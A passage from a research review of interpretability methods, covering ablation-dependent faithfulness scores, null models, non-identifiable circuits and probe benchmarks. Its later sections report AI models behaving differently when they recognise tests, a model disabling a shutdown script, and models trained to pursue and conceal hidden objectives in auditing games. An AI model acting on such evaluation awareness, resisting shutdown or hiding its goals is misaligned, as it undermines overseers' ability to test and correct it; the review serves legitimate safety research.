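Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small by training a direction in the eighth-layer MLP to carry the order of the two names. Patching along it reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the entire MLP increased the difference by 8%, which is odd if the layer normally carries this information. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They don't reject the method altogether. A direction in the residual stream, the running total that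 passes between layers, reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference on average. After the same check, it still reduced the difference by 127.5%.

Wu and colleagues reply that the check can reject a direction everyone accepts. In the small network, they split the third unit's direction into a part that cannot affect the output and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder gave 1.8 instead of 5, so by Makelov's test the true carrier looks like an illusion. But the 1.8 depends on the vector's length. Makelov's patching formula requires a vector of length one, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives 5. The illusory direction's rescaled remainder also gives 5, because the network has only one output and both remainders point the same way. The check therefore cannot separate the two directions in this example, though it may be useful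 in a larger model.

Wu and colleagues also object that the effect in GPT-2 is too small. The MLP patch changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a null result. They warn that a percentage change in logit difference can sound impressive when nothing has happened. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, the logit difference halves but the model still chooses the same name. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three components with effects this strong would together reliably change the answer.

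The two sides disagree less than it may seem. Wu and colleagues also conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order, but they reject the word "illusion" because they see these effects as facts about the geometry of a network's representations. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels "dormant" and "disconnected" are artificial in the small network, because rotating the hidden units would swap the two roles. They think the distinction is meaningful in a real model, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

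### Scores that depend on the ablation

The 87% figure for the indirect-object circuit comes from one way of switching off the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation, including whether to cut whole heads or only the connections between them, what value to substitute, and which token positions to change. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made the same choices.

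They tested the circuit again with different settings. Cutting connections instead of heads raised the score substantially. When they also respected the circuit's token positions, the median rose well above 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This is a problem because these settings match the published diagram most closely. Substituting values from individual prompts instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. Some settings produced scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit favoured the wrong name.

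The score also depends on whether the results are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the totals gives 4/4.1, or 98%. But the circuit scores 75% on the first prompt and 1,000% on the second, which average about 538%. Wang and colleagues divided one average by another, the method that gives 98% here. When Miller and colleagues scored prompts separately, a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half spanned as much as 50 percentage points. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

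Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task. Setting heads to zero tests whether the circuit can determine that a name should come next as well as which name it should be. Replacing them with averages preserves the information that a name comes next, so it tests only the choice between names. They show this dependence on the ablation in tiny transformers compiled from known programs. In one of them, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zeroing the connection destroys that information, but copying its value from another input changes nothing, so the connection is part of the correct circuit only when the ablation is zeroing. Three automatic circuit finders had seemed to make errors on these models, but all three could recover the circuit perfectly when Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define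 the correct circuit and to search for it.

That is a good defence against the charge that faithfulness scores are arbitrary, as long as researchers report the ablation with the score. It does less to explain why scores vary between prompts, since they still vary when the method is fixed.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

A spread between prompts can also hide a feature that works one way on some inputs and the opposite way on others. Suppose researchers ablate a feature on 100 prompts. The logit difference falls by 3 on 60 of them and rises by 2 on the other 40. The average change is

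(60 × (−3) + 40 × 2)/100 = −1,

the same as for a feature that lowers every prompt by 1. If the split were 40 and 60, the average would be zero, and the researchers might discard a feature that affects every prompt.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note, reports two real cases. In the first, an intervention made a sparse-autoencoder feature seem important for the indirect-object task as a whole, but a picture of its activations showed that it was involved in only one of the two name orders. In the second, researchers added a vector to a model's activations to shift its answers about gun rights. The average moved smoothly in the intended direction, but a significant fraction of the examples moved the other way.

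The note recommends reporting the variance along with the mean, but calls this only a partial remedy. High variance shows that something differs between prompts, but not what. If researchers keep dividing the prompts in different ways, some division will usually produce a pattern by chance, so they need a reason for the division before they look.

### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

In causal abstraction, researchers also have to choose the translation between network and algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible translation is allowed, any algorithm can be matched to any network that solves the same task. The proof mainly assumes that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some activation that produces it. A sufficiently complicated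 translation can then itself perform the algorithm's computation.

They also tested networks that cannot do the task. They trained flexible translations for language models with random weights and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on indirect-object sentences. On the shapes puzzle, where guessing would give about 50%, small random networks exceeded 80%. A reader who saw only these scores would conclude that the networks had learned the algorithms.

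The obvious reply is to restrict the translation, for example to rotations. Rotations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained language model, and their accuracy followed the model's progress on the task much more closely than that of flexible translations. Yet Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring simple translations, and some features may be encoded in complicated ways. Geiger and colleagues accept that a claim about an algorithm always depends on which translations are permitted. They think the choice should depend on what the explanation is for, with particular attention to whether it generalises. This suggests testing translations on new data. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible translations on names absent from the training data, accuracy was low.

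Simple translations have problems too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, used a translation only slightly more flexible than a rotation and invented a grammatical rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They still found a direction in Pythia-1b, a small language model, along which swapping the subject's gender changed whether the verb was singular or plural. The translation had joined a direction that separates men from women to an unrelated one that controls verbs. This resembles the illusion in the three-unit network, except that neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant.

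### Designing an intervention that could fail

Nobody would propose that the model uses the made-up grammar rule, but the same researchers found a more plausible mechanism when they studied addition. They trained a direction in Llama 3.1 8B so that patching along it changed the tens digit as the school method predicts, which made it seem to represent carrying the one. To test whether the model needed this direction, they removed the two-dimensional plane containing it. Accuracy on two-digit sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. The supposed carrying mechanism was therefore barely more important than a random part of the layer, though Sutter and colleagues note that other parts might have compensated for its loss.

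A control of equal size is valuable because almost any large enough disturbance changes a model's output. Without one, researchers cannot tell whether an effect comes from the part they labelled or from the amount of damage they did. The effect should also be specific. If a diagram labels a head as carrying the order of two names, changing that head should switch the names without affecting the grammar. Many kinds of damage would make the model worse at choosing a name, but few would cause this specific error, so the error raises the likelihood ratio much more than a general loss of accuracy does.

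Researchers should also fix the prediction before seeing the result and test it on inputs that were not used to find the hypothesis. A trained direction or translation is especially likely to need fresh inputs because it can memorise the examples it was fitted to. Wu and colleagues raised this objection to another of Makelov's experiments, which trained a direction to swap a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only insert one particular answer.

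Wang and colleagues came close to meeting all these conditions by changing the model's input. Their circuit detects the repeated name and avoids it, so repeating the other name as well should cause errors. They added a middle sentence to the prompt, such as "Mary had a good day", before John hands over the milk. The model then gave the wrong name the higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they put John in the middle sentence instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, which rules out the extra sentence itself as the cause. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit. They also found that some heads attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis had not covered, so the diagram helped them predict the error but did not fully explain how it arises.

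## The view that a picture must beat a null model and state its assumptions

Interventions can succeed in networks that lack the mechanism a researcher is looking for, as Sutter and colleagues found when they fitted an algorithm to language models with random weights. Some researchers conclude that interpretability should follow statistical practice. Before accepting a picture, they want to know how often the method produces a similar one when there is nothing to find, how much the picture changes with the data, and whether a different picture would fit equally well.

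*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the broadest case for this view. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict which situations were emotional, because it did not correct for multiple comparisons. If researchers test 10,000 places at the usual 5% threshold, about 500 will pass by chance.

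### Sentiment in a network with random weights

To create their own version of the dead salmon study, the researchers gave BERT, an early language model, random weights. They ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, averaged each layer's activations over each sentence, and found the main directions along which these averages varied. They then drew a grid with one cell for each direction in each layer, and coloured the cells whose correlation with positive or negative sentiment had a p-value below 0.05. A reader could easily mistake the coloured cells for places where BERT represents sentiment. A probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

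The researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons, and they expect it to remove these weak correlations. The probe is a harder case because even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn that some activations go with bad reviews. Its success is real, but it isn't evidence of what BERT learned in training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail.

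- Estimation error means that the result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or that the analysis lacks a needed correction.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the model poorly.
- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim occurs when, for example, researchers show that a probe can read out a concept and report that the network computes with it.

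The BERT grid combines estimation error with a mismatch. Ordinary statistical practice deals with estimation error, and null models expose many mismatches.

A null model can also supply a significance test. The researchers score the real model, score B null models in the same way, and compute

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 20 null models the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are just enough to pass a 5% threshold. The researchers applied this test to probes for sentiment, using 1,000 sentences and 100 random versions of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions. The gap did grow in later layers. The probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that BERT represents sentiment, though BERT may still represent it.

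### What a random network still computes

One objection to this view is that a random network's layers still pass on much of the information in the input. If a trained model does no better than a random one, the information may be present in both.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes trained to recognise parts of speech did significantly better on BERT's middle layers than on random networks, but not on its other layers. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information. Much of it is available from the words themselves and survives random layers, so the comparison measures what the trained layers add.

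In one experiment, researchers tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer, accounted for about 45% of the variation. After the embeddings passed through layers with random weights, the figure fell to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the last layer. A map drawn from that layer would therefore be evidence that the model represents geography, but most of the map would come from the embeddings.

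The choice of null model depends on which rival explanation a researcher wants to rule out. The paper suggests several null models, and most take little effort to make.

| Null model | What it preserves | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input | Any network of this shape would give the result |
| Random layers on trained embeddings | What the model learned about single tokens | The information was already in the embeddings |
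| One block of layers made random | What the rest of the model learned | The result does not depend on that block's training |
| Activations rotated at random | Distances and angles between activations | The individual neurons have no special role |
| Partly trained model | What the model learned early | The result appears before the ability does |
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the method's flexibility | The method would fit any labels |

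A null model that is strict for one claim can be useless for another. Rotating the activations is a good test of a claim about single neurons, but it barely affects a linear probe, whose weights can rotate with the activations. The paper calls beating a randomized network "a low bar", and researchers have obtained plausible heatmaps and SAE features from randomized networks.

### Random circuits

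The natural comparison for a circuit is a random set of connections in the same model. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) built tests on this comparison and applied them to six circuits. Two came from models compiled from known programs. The other four came from trained models and included the indirect-object circuit and a "greater-than" circuit, which helps GPT-2 small complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

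Three of the tests check whether a circuit meets an ideal. An ideal circuit should be as likely to outperform the full model on an input as to do worse. Removing it should leave a model whose performance is unrelated to the original's. Each of its connections should matter more than one on a randomly added path. The compiled circuits passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed two and a circuit for Python documentation passed one, while the indirect-object and greater-than circuits passed none. These results may overstate how close the circuits are to the ideal, because a circuit passes whenever the data fail to reveal a violation. Passing is therefore easier with a small or noisy sample, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the first two tests miss a violation.

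The comparison with random circuits went better. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits matched the full model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections. But the researchers could remove about 20% of the indirect-object circuit and half of the greater-than circuit without making either less faithful, so a diagram can easily beat chance and still include many unnecessary arrows.

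The damage from removing a circuit was a poor guide. When the researchers removed components by substituting activations from a similar prompt, removing the indirect-object or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model.

### Two diagrams for one network

No comparison with a random network can decide between two mechanisms that a trained network might be using. An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence fits only that one, among explanations of the kind sought. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how identifiability can fail with a network that has two internal units. The input X is 0 or 1, both units copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1:

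A = X, B = X, Y = A or B.

Suppose a researcher proposes a circuit that contains only A and tests it by setting B to zero. The output still equals X, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. A circuit that contains only B is also perfectly faithful, because the output still equals X when A is set to zero. The two diagrams are the same size, so the researcher can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one, and running the test on more inputs won't help either.

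A different experiment can distinguish the diagrams. When X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1. The diagram with only B predicts 0, because it treats A as irrelevant. The diagram with only A fails in the same way when the researcher changes B. Only the diagram with both units predicts every result.

The paper expresses this in general terms by giving each explanation e an average error,

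L(e) = average over questions q of D(model's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The problem is identifiable if exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest error. With ordinary outputs as the only questions, three explanations of the two-unit network have an error of zero: A alone, B alone, and both together. Once the questions include changes to single units, only the last remains. Adding questions can never enlarge the set of perfect explanations. In a large model, however, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

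Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the candidates in networks that had learned their task from data. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. For example,

(a or b) and not (a and b)

gives the same answers as

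(a and not b) or (b and not a),

but the intermediate steps differ. If both inputs are 1, both parts of the first formula are active before the "not", while both parts of the second are inactive.

The researchers tested every possible circuit in this network by deleting everything else, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. Each circuit had an average of about 536 readings consistent with its activations, for a total of 45,543. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

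These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. The network has only 18 connections, so the 85 circuits must overlap a good deal, and Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. But the two algorithms do differ, and even perfect interchange accuracy is not enough to choose between them.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models learn many tasks, so they may have fewer alternative explanations than these networks do. Méloux and colleagues accept that the result may not carry over to larger models, but they think anyone who expects multiple readings to disappear there should show why.

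### Circuits that change with the data

Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, but they can repeat a search and check whether it finds the same circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) did this for three models and three standard tasks, using a family of fast methods that estimate each connection's importance from gradients. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no connections.

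They varied the data in three ways. Bootstrap resampling draws prompts from the original set with replacement, so each new set repeats some prompts and leaves out about a third. With this method the average overlap was 0.561, which is what two circuits of 100 connections have when they share about 72. It was 0.790 with newly generated prompts and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. So a published diagram may be mostly right about which connections matter, but a fair share of its arrows would probably change if the study were repeated.

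Part of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the researchers measured each connection's effect exactly on every indirect-object prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, so the same connection mattered much more on some prompts than on others. The fast approximation added more variation, and the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Changes in settings had larger effects. On the greater-than task in a version of Llama 3.2, two reasonable sets of choices gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared only three. Each circuit's answer differed from the full model's on about 20% of inputs. On the indirect-object task, circuits of six and nine connections shared only one. This is weaker evidence that a model can have two good but different explanations, because both circuits disagreed with the model on more than two-thirds of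 inputs.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard recommend that papers report the average overlap under resampling, justify their settings, and show how the circuit changes with the type of intervention. They tested only one family of methods, and their overlap score counts trivial and vital connections equally, so the vital connections could stay the same even when the diagram as a whole changes.

The result of comparing circuits can depend as much on the method of comparison as on the circuits. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compares two kinds of model trained to predict steps of simple logical proofs, an ordinary one and one whose training forced 75% of the weights to zero. The lists of the ten attention heads with the most connections in each model's circuit had an average overlap of 0.666, roughly what two lists have when they share eight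 heads. A reader might conclude that the models use the same heads.

But many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, without changing the circuits or the scores, the overlap fell to 0.028, or less than one shared head on average.

Sheng and Fu ranked several training conditions by the share of the model their circuits used, and the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the search or represented attention differently. So a claim about the relative size of circuits can be reliable even when a claim about which heads they contain is not. Sheng and Fu ask researchers to report what they extracted, the threshold, the rule for ties, the random baseline and the level at which they compared circuits.

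### How often papers state their assumptions

Two audits from 2026 examined whether published papers meet standards like these. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, took their standard from econometrics, where papers are expected to state the assumptions behind their causal claims. They complain that interpretability papers often report a good score, such as high faithfulness, instead of those assumptions.

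One coder read ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on its assumptions, though six discussed some of them. None fully tested whether an assumption was false, but three did a partial check. Five treated a score as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to hold, and three did so in part. The other two were critiques of existing methods.

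Lin and Liu then gave two coders 30 papers. Again neither found a section on assumptions, but this is weak evidence because they saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, not the main text, where such a section would usually be. Nineteen papers counted as substituting a score for assumptions under a strict rule for settling disagreements, and 26 did under a permissive one. Agreement between the coders was modest, at 0.43 for substitution and 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

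Under the proposed rule, a paper should say in its abstract whether its claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. It should list its assumptions in a numbered section. For each main assumption, it should give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumption failed. Lin and Liu would list three assumptions for the indirect-object circuit: that it includes every relevant pathway, that patching does not activate others, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. They give the circuit paper no credit in their audit for testing an assumption, although its completeness tests, which the circuit partly failed, checked the first one. An audit that looks for a dedicated section can miss tests reported under another name.

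Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them. They placed each method and claim on Pearl's scale of association, intervention and counterfactual. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used wording that could imply more than the method established. Most of these were one level too high, typically when a paper reported a patching experiment and then referred to "the circuit", as though there could be only one. About 12% were two levels too high. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the text.

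Language models, mainly Claude Opus 4.5, did the coding, with some human checks. Seven models later repeated the classification with moderate agreement. The result depends on how strictly one reads ordinary words. If a phrase like "the circuit" counts as just a name, the rate falls to 47%. When Claude Opus 4.5 repeated the task with a fixed prompt, it found a gap in only 41.9% of claims. The coders also ignored hedges, so they counted "may encode" the same as "encodes".

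The scale is not entirely settled. The instructions for the coders place "encodes" at the counterfactual level, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer other researchers lists "X encodes Y" as an example of association. A paper that followed the checklist could therefore have failed the audit. Joshi and colleagues say nobody should cite the rate as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy, and they attribute the rate to a lack of shared vocabulary. Researchers use the checklist to record what they measured, the level of their evidence and of their claim, the alternatives they have not ruled out, what they varied to test robustness, and where the result applies.

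### Naming the falsifier in advance

A list of assumptions is easy to write after the results are in. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes that researchers pair each kind of positive result with a control that could refute it, and fix both before they look at the test data. The control should resemble the real intervention as closely as possible but contain no information about the variable in the claim.

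As a test case, Eftekharizadeh examined whether language models use the real cause of an answer when they explain it. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models' explanations rarely mentioned the expert, but a model might still use the cue without naming it, so Eftekharizadeh also studied the models' internals.

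| Result that looks like evidence | Innocent explanation | Control that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | They matter for any text | Equally important components do as well |
| Patching activations from the answer changes the explanation | Any foreign activation would change it | Activations with a different cue do the same |
| A direction in the activations predicts the cue | The model stores the cue but does not use it | A direction fitted to scrambled labels has the same effect |

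In the most persuasive case, a direction predicted the cue almost perfectly, and editing the activations along it changed the model's output more than editing along a random direction with matching geometry. But when Eftekharizadeh repeated the fitting procedure with scrambled cue labels, the resulting direction reproduced 61–76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the expert had named.

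None of the three kinds of evidence passed its control in the three main models. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real edits and the control edits were unequal in size, which could also explain the difference. Eftekharizadeh reported both the pass and this problem instead of changing the rule afterwards. A failed control means that this experiment has not established that the model uses the cue. The model may still use it, so the standard is much more useful for blocking a claim than for supporting the opposite claim.

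### Several true explanations, and early science

Some philosophers of science doubt that a system must have one correct explanation. A model can be correctly described both as adding two numbers and as combining an approximate total with an exact final digit, since these descriptions are at different levels. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by fixing what they wanted to explain and how they could simplify it. They also acknowledge that scientists sometimes accept rival explanations. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

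Judging an explanation only by its usefulness works as long as its rivals predict the same results for anything a user might want to do. In the two-unit network, someone who believed the diagram with only A would wrongly expect that removing A would disable the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic position, but recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, so that users can see where the explanations differ. It adds that researchers who believe in one true algorithm need identifiability even more, because without it their evidence can't single out that algorithm.

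The demand for stated assumptions may also come too early. Olah and Jermyn point out that the meaning of a concept like "feature" is still in dispute, which makes the assumptions behind it hard to list. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work that aims only to produce hypotheses. Lin and Liu likewise apply their rule only to papers that use causal language, and reply that an intervention depends on assumptions whether or not anyone writes them down. They worry, however, that authors will paste in a standard list without thinking.

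The exemption for exploration is reasonable but easy to abuse, because a picture first used to generate ideas can soon be presented elsewhere as a finding. The extra computation is a weaker excuse for skipping a null model. Shuffling labels or rotating activations requires no retraining, and some of these comparisons take only one extra run of the model.

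## The view that a picture is worth what it lets people do

People who hold this view test a picture on a practical task, preferably one that makes sense without mentioning features or circuits. They expect the picture to improve on the results of methods that take less effort.

This view predates feature dashboards and attribution graphs. In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim divided evaluations of explanations into three kinds. An application-grounded evaluation gives the explanation to people doing real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. A human-grounded evaluation also uses people but gives them a simpler task, such as predicting a model's output. A functionally grounded evaluation replaces people with a calculated proxy for quality, such as the depth of a decision tree. This kind takes the least time and money,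 but someone has to check that the proxy tracks what people need.

Researchers mostly judged sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by a proxy: how accurately they reconstruct activations from a few features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between accuracy and the number of features used. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team says it now thinks this was a mistake, because nobody could say what a smaller error let anyone do. Reconstruction accuracy can also be a poor guide to whether the features are right. In a synthetic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

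The team now tests its work on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems in today's models that stand in for problems expected in future ones. Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved perfectly on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but largely because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted from the model's activations a direction associated with being tested, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better.

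The Google DeepMind team also recommends trying the simplest method first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. Once the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team ended its investigation without examining the model's internals.

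### Feature probes and plain probes

The team changed its mind partly because of a project on detecting harmful requests, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described in March 2025. They compared two kinds of probe on a version of Gemma 2. A plain linear probe takes a weighted sum of all the activations at one point in the model, while an SAE probe uses only one or a few features. They expected the SAE probe to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

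The researchers trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests. They tested the probes on prompts from different sources, with different jailbreaks from those used in training. The test also included harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as an instruction to repeat the text in capitals. The researchers measured success with the AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

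The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set. Probes with about 20 features fitted it well but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also lost accuracy, so the SAE was missing some of the relevant information.

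One task could be a bad match for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tests SAE probes on 113 datasets, with questions as varied as whether a headline made the front page and whether an athlete plays basketball. It measures how much a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes among the options if they tried several kinds of probe, picked the best on validation data and then used it on new examples. With plenty of data, the practitioner would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would fall slightly. SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain when examples were scarce or one class was rare, and they generally did worse than a plain probe when labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data.

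One failure involved a feature labeled "mentions of living rooms", which looked right on its dashboard. It identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99, but on French translations the score fell to 0.64 because the feature did not activate on the French phrase. Someone relying on the label would have expected the feature to work in both languages.

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues could partly reproduce such an advantage by changing which tokens the probes could use. When both kinds of probe used only the last token of a prompt, the SAE probe won on 2.2% of datasets. It won on 19.6% when it could use features from every token while the plain probe was still limited to the last one. When the researchers added a plain probe that learned which tokens to attend to, the SAE probe's share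 of wins fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that promising results kept disappearing whenever they looked hard for a strong baseline.

### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

A feature could be a poor detector and still be useful for steering, which means changing activations to push a model's output towards some topic. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both uses on two sizes of Gemma 2. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the labels on Neuronpedia's dashboards and had a language model write passages with and without each concept. For steering, another language model rated the output from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

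3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

which punishes a low rating on any one of the three. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero anywhere gives zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Finetuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
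| SAE feature whose label names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

The SAE results depend heavily on how the researchers choose a feature. The feature whose label named the concept was a mediocre detector, and using labelled examples to choose a feature often produced a better one. But the better detectors were no better for steering, so success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other. Wu and colleagues attribute some of the poor results to the automatic labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas.

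*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) supports this explanation. The researchers labelled features with the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They looked for features that were often active in posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", but rarely in other posts, and kept the 50 best matches from each site. On several sites, these features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA models, though not as well as prompting. The features did better even when the researchers left out the step that selected features for their effect on the output.

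The comparison with LoRA slightly favors the features, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts. The tags were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher with them. But easier tags alone do not explain why the gap between features and prompting nearly closed on the concept rating. The AxBench result is therefore evidence against the features combined with their automatic labels, and the labels explain part of the poor result.

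### The auditing game

In the best-known success, published in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a language model's answers during training, even where users would want something else.

*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, describes the training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. They then used sample conversations to train it to exploit 47 of these biases, and it also exploited the other five without being shown how. The researchers also trained it to conceal the objective when asked, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*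 reports.

Four teams took part. The three that received the model's weights and a sample of its training data found the objective, and the fourth did not. Two of the successful teams could use SAEs, and they quickly came across features related to the biases of reward models. These features gave them a useful clue but weren't necessary, since the third team succeeded without SAEs. Four teams are too few to show whether the features made success more likely or only faster. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which of them mattered.

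The result may have depended heavily on the data being searched. The Google DeepMind team admires the experiment but points out that the sample included some of the invented documents, which were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search". Suppose a team looks up which texts activate a feature for reward models and finds a document about chocolate in recipes. The team has learned something important about how the model was trained. But an SAE from a model that wasn't trained on that document could also have a feature for reward models, and searching with it would turn up the same document. Repeating the search with such a model would show how much of the discovery depended on the altered model's internals.

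In *AuditBench*, a larger experiment, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and to avoid admitting it. The agent could always chat with the model, and in each condition it had one extra tool. It won if any of its ten final guesses was right.

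With chat alone, the agent won 35.5% of games. The best tool raised the rate to 58% without using the model's internals. It used a second language model to write many text openings for the target to continue. Tools that read or changed activations helped somewhat on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had only light training against confessing, but were slightly harmful, on average, on models trained more strongly against confessing. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model.

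The SAE did help in one case, a model that was selectively sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 games without the SAE and in 8 of 16 with it, because features about AI governance led it to ask about specific laws. Two of the tools that did not use the model's internals did better, with 15 of 16 each.

### What usefulness shows about the model

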